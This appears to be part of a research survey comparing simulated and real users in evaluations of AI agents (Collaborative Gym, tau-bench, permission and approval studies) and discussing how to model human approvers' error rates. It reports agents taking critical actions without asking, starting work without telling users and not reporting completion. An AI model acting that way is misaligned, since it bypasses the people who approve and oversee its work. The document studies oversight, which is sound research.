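The simulated user ran on GPT-4o and had private information about each task, such as a budget limit. It could answer a question, give feedback, do some of the work, wait, or end the session. The real users were 99 people who had relevant expertise or needed such work done. They took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task.

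The first four rows of the table are for the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o:

| | Simulated user | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans delivered | 73.5% | 100% |
| Related-work sections delivered | 97.0% | 100% |
| Data analyses delivered | 89.1% | 100% |
| Automatic grade for related-work sections (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.660 |
| Sessions with a communication failure by the agent | 80% | 65% |
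| Sessions where the agent misjudged its tools or limits | 13% | 28% |

Real and simulated users could lead a developer to opposite conclusions about travel planning. Working alone, the agent delivered 87.3% of the plans, with an average grade of 0.591. With the simulated user, the grade rose to 0.667 but fewer plans arrived. If a missing plan counts as zero, the averages are

alone: 0.873 × 0.591 ≈ 0.52, with the simulated user: 0.735 × 0.667 ≈ 0.49.

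By this measure, involving a user made the results slightly worse. Yet real users preferred the plan they had made with the agent to the agent's own plan in 86% of sessions. In data analysis, the average likewise fell from 0.40 to 0.39, but real users preferred the joint result 74% of the time. People may favour work they contributed to, so these preferences probably overstate the improvement.

Shao and colleagues credit the perfect delivery rate to people making sure the task got finished. Real sessions averaged 42 actions by the person and agent combined, whereas simulated sessions had a limit of 30 steps. The limit may not explain the missing travel plans, because the agent never reached 30 actions of its own in that task. Unless the user's steps also counted towards the limit, the simulated user must have ended some sessions with nothing in the document, which someone planning a real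 trip would be unlikely to do.

Three of the researchers also read 150 sessions with simulated users and 150 with real ones, and recorded what the agent did wrong. The communication failures included starting work without telling the user and not reporting when the work was done. The types of failure that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real users too (rank correlation 0.80 across 26 types). Simulation therefore seems useful for finding an agent's typical weaknesses.

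The simulation was less reliable for some failures that matter for approvals. The agent took a critical action without asking first in 18% of real sessions and 8% of simulated ones. It failed to ask about an unclear request in 11% of real sessions and 5% of simulated ones, and failed to check whether a request was feasible in 13% and 3%, respectively. Real people probably made vaguer and more unusual requests, which gave the agent more opportunities to go wrong. Some of the difference may also come from the tools, because real sessions used live web searches and simulated ones used fixed databases.

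Shao and colleagues checked their simulated user by showing people pairs of sessions and asking which one, if either, was simulated. When a pair had one real and one simulated user, people said they were indistinguishable 26% of the time. When people did choose, they were right 56.9% of the time, which could be chance. So the simulated user's behaviour looks plausible, but a simulated user can write like a real one and still catch far more errors.

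### Simulated customers are more polite

The largest direct comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a user asks an agent to do something such as change a flight or return an order. In 165 tasks, 451 people from Prolific played the customer, and the study compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent always ran on GPT-5.2.

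One agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated user. With most general-purpose models playing the user, it succeeded more often than with people. It succeeded less often than with people when the user was played by any of four models trained to imitate users, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

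GPT-4o shows how different the conversations were:

| Share of the user's messages | Real people | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real users asked for help with a return and left the agent to ask for details, whereas simulated users tended to give an order number and email address straight away. Real users also complained more. An agent that has only dealt with simulated users has had little practice finding out what someone wants.

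Zhou, Sun and colleagues score each difference by dividing twice the smaller value by the sum of the two values and multiplying by 100. For politeness, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100 ≈ 48. The researchers combine these scores with measures of success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. On this index, groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0. More capable models didn't consistently score higher.

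Telling a model to behave more like a person isn't an easy solution either. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users do not always make an agent look much better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. It defined the levels by how many of an agent's five runs with a simulated user succeeded, from none to all, so the average success rate across the levels was 50%. With people in the United States, the rate was fairly close, at 45.2%.

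The rates for individual levels were further apart. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Some of the first gap is probably due to how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and will then do better on average in later runs with any user. This selection effect can't easily explain the second gap, although three tasks per level is a small sample.

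### The same decision given to people and to models

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of simulated and real users' behaviour were still scarce. A few studies have since given people and language models the same items to approve or judge. In all of them, the model's task was to decide well, so they show how a model differs from people as a reviewer but don't test how well it can imitate them.

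In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged every case of overreach, while people who had to approve every action blocked only 60%. Flagging an action only sends it to a person, so the model could flag actions more readily than people could block them.

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compared smartphone users' decisions on app permission requests with those of language models. The users made 14,682 decisions about whether an app should get access to things such as their location, contacts or camera. The models decided on the same requests, with or without a short statement of the user's privacy preferences.

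The models agreed with the majority of people on up to 86% of the requests, but with some individuals on as few as 27%. If 60 out of 100 people allow a request, for example, a model that allows it agrees with the majority but disagrees with 40 people. Adding the privacy statement brought agreement up to 100% for some users and lowered it for others.

When a request had a clear right answer, the model's decision was often safer than the user's. Groschupp and colleagues showed users the model decisions that differed from their own, along with the model's reasons, and the users preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. The reasons may have persuaded them whether or not the choice was better. A model that makes safer decisions than people is useful as a reviewer, but using it to simulate users would make an approval prompt look more effective than it is.

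Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared how people and models judged a finished conversation with an agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on completing the task. A simulated user can therefore overrate the experience of using an agent while underrating its results.

Some tests script the approver's decision instead of simulating it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes 100 retail cases that each model went through twice, once with the action approved and once with it refused. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of the 100 approved actions and carried out none of the refused ones. Scripted decisions can show whether an agent obeys a refusal, but not how often people would refuse when they should.

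### What a fixed error rate could represent

A simulated user would be more realistic if, instead of catching every error, it randomly approved a fixed share of faulty requests and refused a fixed share of sound ones. To imitate Anthropic's testers, it would refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The rate at which a simulated user approves harmful requests would have to be measured separately for each interface. Hossain and colleagues' redesigned prompt more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved. A simulation that used the same rate for the old and new prompts would have shown no benefit from the redesign.

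A fixed rate also can't represent declining attention. A simulated user that refused 13.6% of dangerous commands throughout a session would catch nearly three times as many late in the session as Anthropic's testers did. A catch rate that falls with each prompt, as in the simulated trials of *Approve What, Exactly?*, would match their behavior more closely.

People's approvals depend on how the agent has performed as well as on how many prompts came before. In the user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, people became less willing to grant permissions after the agent made mistakes. To do the same, a simulated user would need to track the agent's errors and approve less often after each one.

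Some people knowingly accept imperfect results. One Magentic-UI participant, for example, was content with five of the six recipes. A simulated approver that accepts faults at a fixed rate could match how often this happens, but it would accept serious faults as often as trivial ones. The same participant might well have rejected a wrong payment. Separate rates for minor and serious faults would be more realistic, if researchers know which faults people consider minor.

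The τ-bench comparison shows how hard it can be to tell tolerance from a missed error. The benchmark's automatic check compares the final state of the database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. If the check were always right, people would have a catch rate of 29% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, no better than guessing.

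But the check is not always right. Later audits found problems with some of the tasks and their scoring. People may also have accepted a different solution that suited them just as well, or missed a wrong change to an order. A simulated user's error rate would combine all of these cases if it were taken from these figures.

An error rate can't represent a change of goal, because the change alters which results count as errors. In *Collaborative Gym*, one person planning a week in London asked the agent partway through for business-class flights with lie-flat beds, then explained that the seven days included travel, and later wanted several options for day six. A simulated user can reveal such wishes one at a time if someone has written them down beforehand. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, several people changed their goal because of something they saw in the results.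 A simulated user would have to form new preferences from the results too, and the test would need a way to grade results against those preferences.

If confidence really is unrelated to accuracy, it is easier to simulate, because the model could draw a confidence rating at random, regardless of whether its decision was right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents' code, participants were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects in some tasks than in others. They ran tests and inspected outputs, so they would have looked careful if judged by the number of checks, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect.

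However, a random confidence rating would not work for every interface. With Magentic-UI's usual display, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones. An error rate alone would be enough for a test that ends with approval, but a test of whether people go back and check again would also need confidence ratings, since doubt usually prompts people to recheck.

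People differ widely, which a single rate doesn't show. In the Magentic-UI sessions, one participant reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another only glanced at results as they appeared. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people.

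These differences matter most when the same person faces several harmful requests. Suppose that half of all users catch 90% of harmful requests and the other half catch 10%, so the average catch rate is 50%. The table compares them with simulated users who all catch 50%, when each user gets five harmful requests:

| | Everyone catches 50% | Half catch 90%, half catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve all five | 3% | 30% |
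| Users who approve at least one | 97% | 70% |

The simulated users would make harm look more widespread than it is and would almost completely hide the people who approve everything. Giving each simulated user its own approval rate would solve this, but it requires data on each person's decisions over many requests.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) trains models to predict when people will intervene while an agent browses the web. The researchers trained one model on all users' sessions and others on groups of users with different styles of working with the agent. People intervened at about one in eight steps, so a model that always predicted no intervention would be right about seven times out of eight while missing every intervention.
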